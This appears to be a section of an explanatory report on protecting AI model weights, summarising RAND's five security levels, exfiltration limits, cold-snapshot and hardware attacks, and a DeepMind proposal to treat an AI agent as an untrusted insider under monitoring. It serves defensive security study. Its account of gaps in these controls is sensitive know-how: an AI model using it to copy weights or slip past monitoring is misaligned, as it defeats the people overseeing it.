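RAND recommends keeping weights and their keys on dedicated machines in a small number of central locations. At its highest security level, it would also ban any method of recovering a lost key. A thief then can't exploit the recovery system, but if the operator loses the key, the data are permanently lost.

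### RAND's five security levels

RAND groups its recommendations into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. A June 2024 revision added to the list of attack methods but left the levels unchanged.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Protection of weights in storage and memory | Physical security | Limit on outgoing data |
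|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption in storage | An ordinary cloud data centre | None |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts | Stronger encryption, with keys in a key management system | Guards and a record of visitors | None |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Machines used only for weights and related secrets | Two locked or guarded entrances, and regular searches | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, as one option for staff who run their own code on the weights |
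| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Trusted execution environments, when available | Nobody can enter alone or in pairs without further approval | About 5% of the weights' size a year across all network connections |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, or sealed hardware that can't output the weights | Armed guards and roughly weekly inspections | 50 GB a month from the isolated network, by any means |

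For cold snapshots, the biggest change comes between SL3 and SL4. A company could meet SL3 and still run its model in readable memory, relying on dedicated machines and a few trusted staff to prevent a hypervisor snapshot. SL2 offers even less protection against a dishonest administrator. RAND excludes insiders from the attackers it considers at that level, although it calls them one of the biggest risks there.

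SL4 requires more than today's hardware appears to provide. Under RAND's definition, the trusted execution environment must resist physical attacks, and RAND noted in 2024 that GPU versions did not. The interposer attacks of 2025 showed that CPU versions are vulnerable too, so operators still have to rely on locks and guards to prevent physical attacks.

RAND said in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, which would require new hardware and probably government help. Its limit of 50 GB a month also looks generous given later work on compression. A 3.6 TB model would take six years to remove, but only four and a half months after sixteen-fold compression. The 140 GB model, once compressed, would fit within one month's allowance. But several people must also review anything that leaves the isolated network.

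These levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has shown by experiment that a system at a given level stops the attackers listed. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

### Developers' commitments and outside checks

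*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's aim of limiting how many people can access model weights without anyone else's approval. To make this practical, it proposes interfaces through which researchers can do their usual work and which security staff can then harden. This closely resembles RAND's recommendation for SL3.

Shah and colleagues also propose treating the AI system itself as an untrusted insider by limiting its access and monitoring its actions. If an AI agent that manages servers has permission to take snapshots, the rules for human administrators should apply to it too, including the need for another person's approval.

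These statements describe what a developer considers good practice. They don't establish how many people can copy its weights today or how well its interfaces would withstand an attack. An outside test is better evidence. RAND asks for a review by an accredited third party at SL2. At SL3, it asks for testing by a highly skilled team that has access to the system's design and an employee's credentials. At SL4, it adds software inside the protected area that continually tries to send data out.

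Such a team could test the defences against cold snapshots by ordering a snapshot of an inference server and trying to move it out of the data centre. The operator would learn how long its staff took to notice, and how much of the model had left by then.
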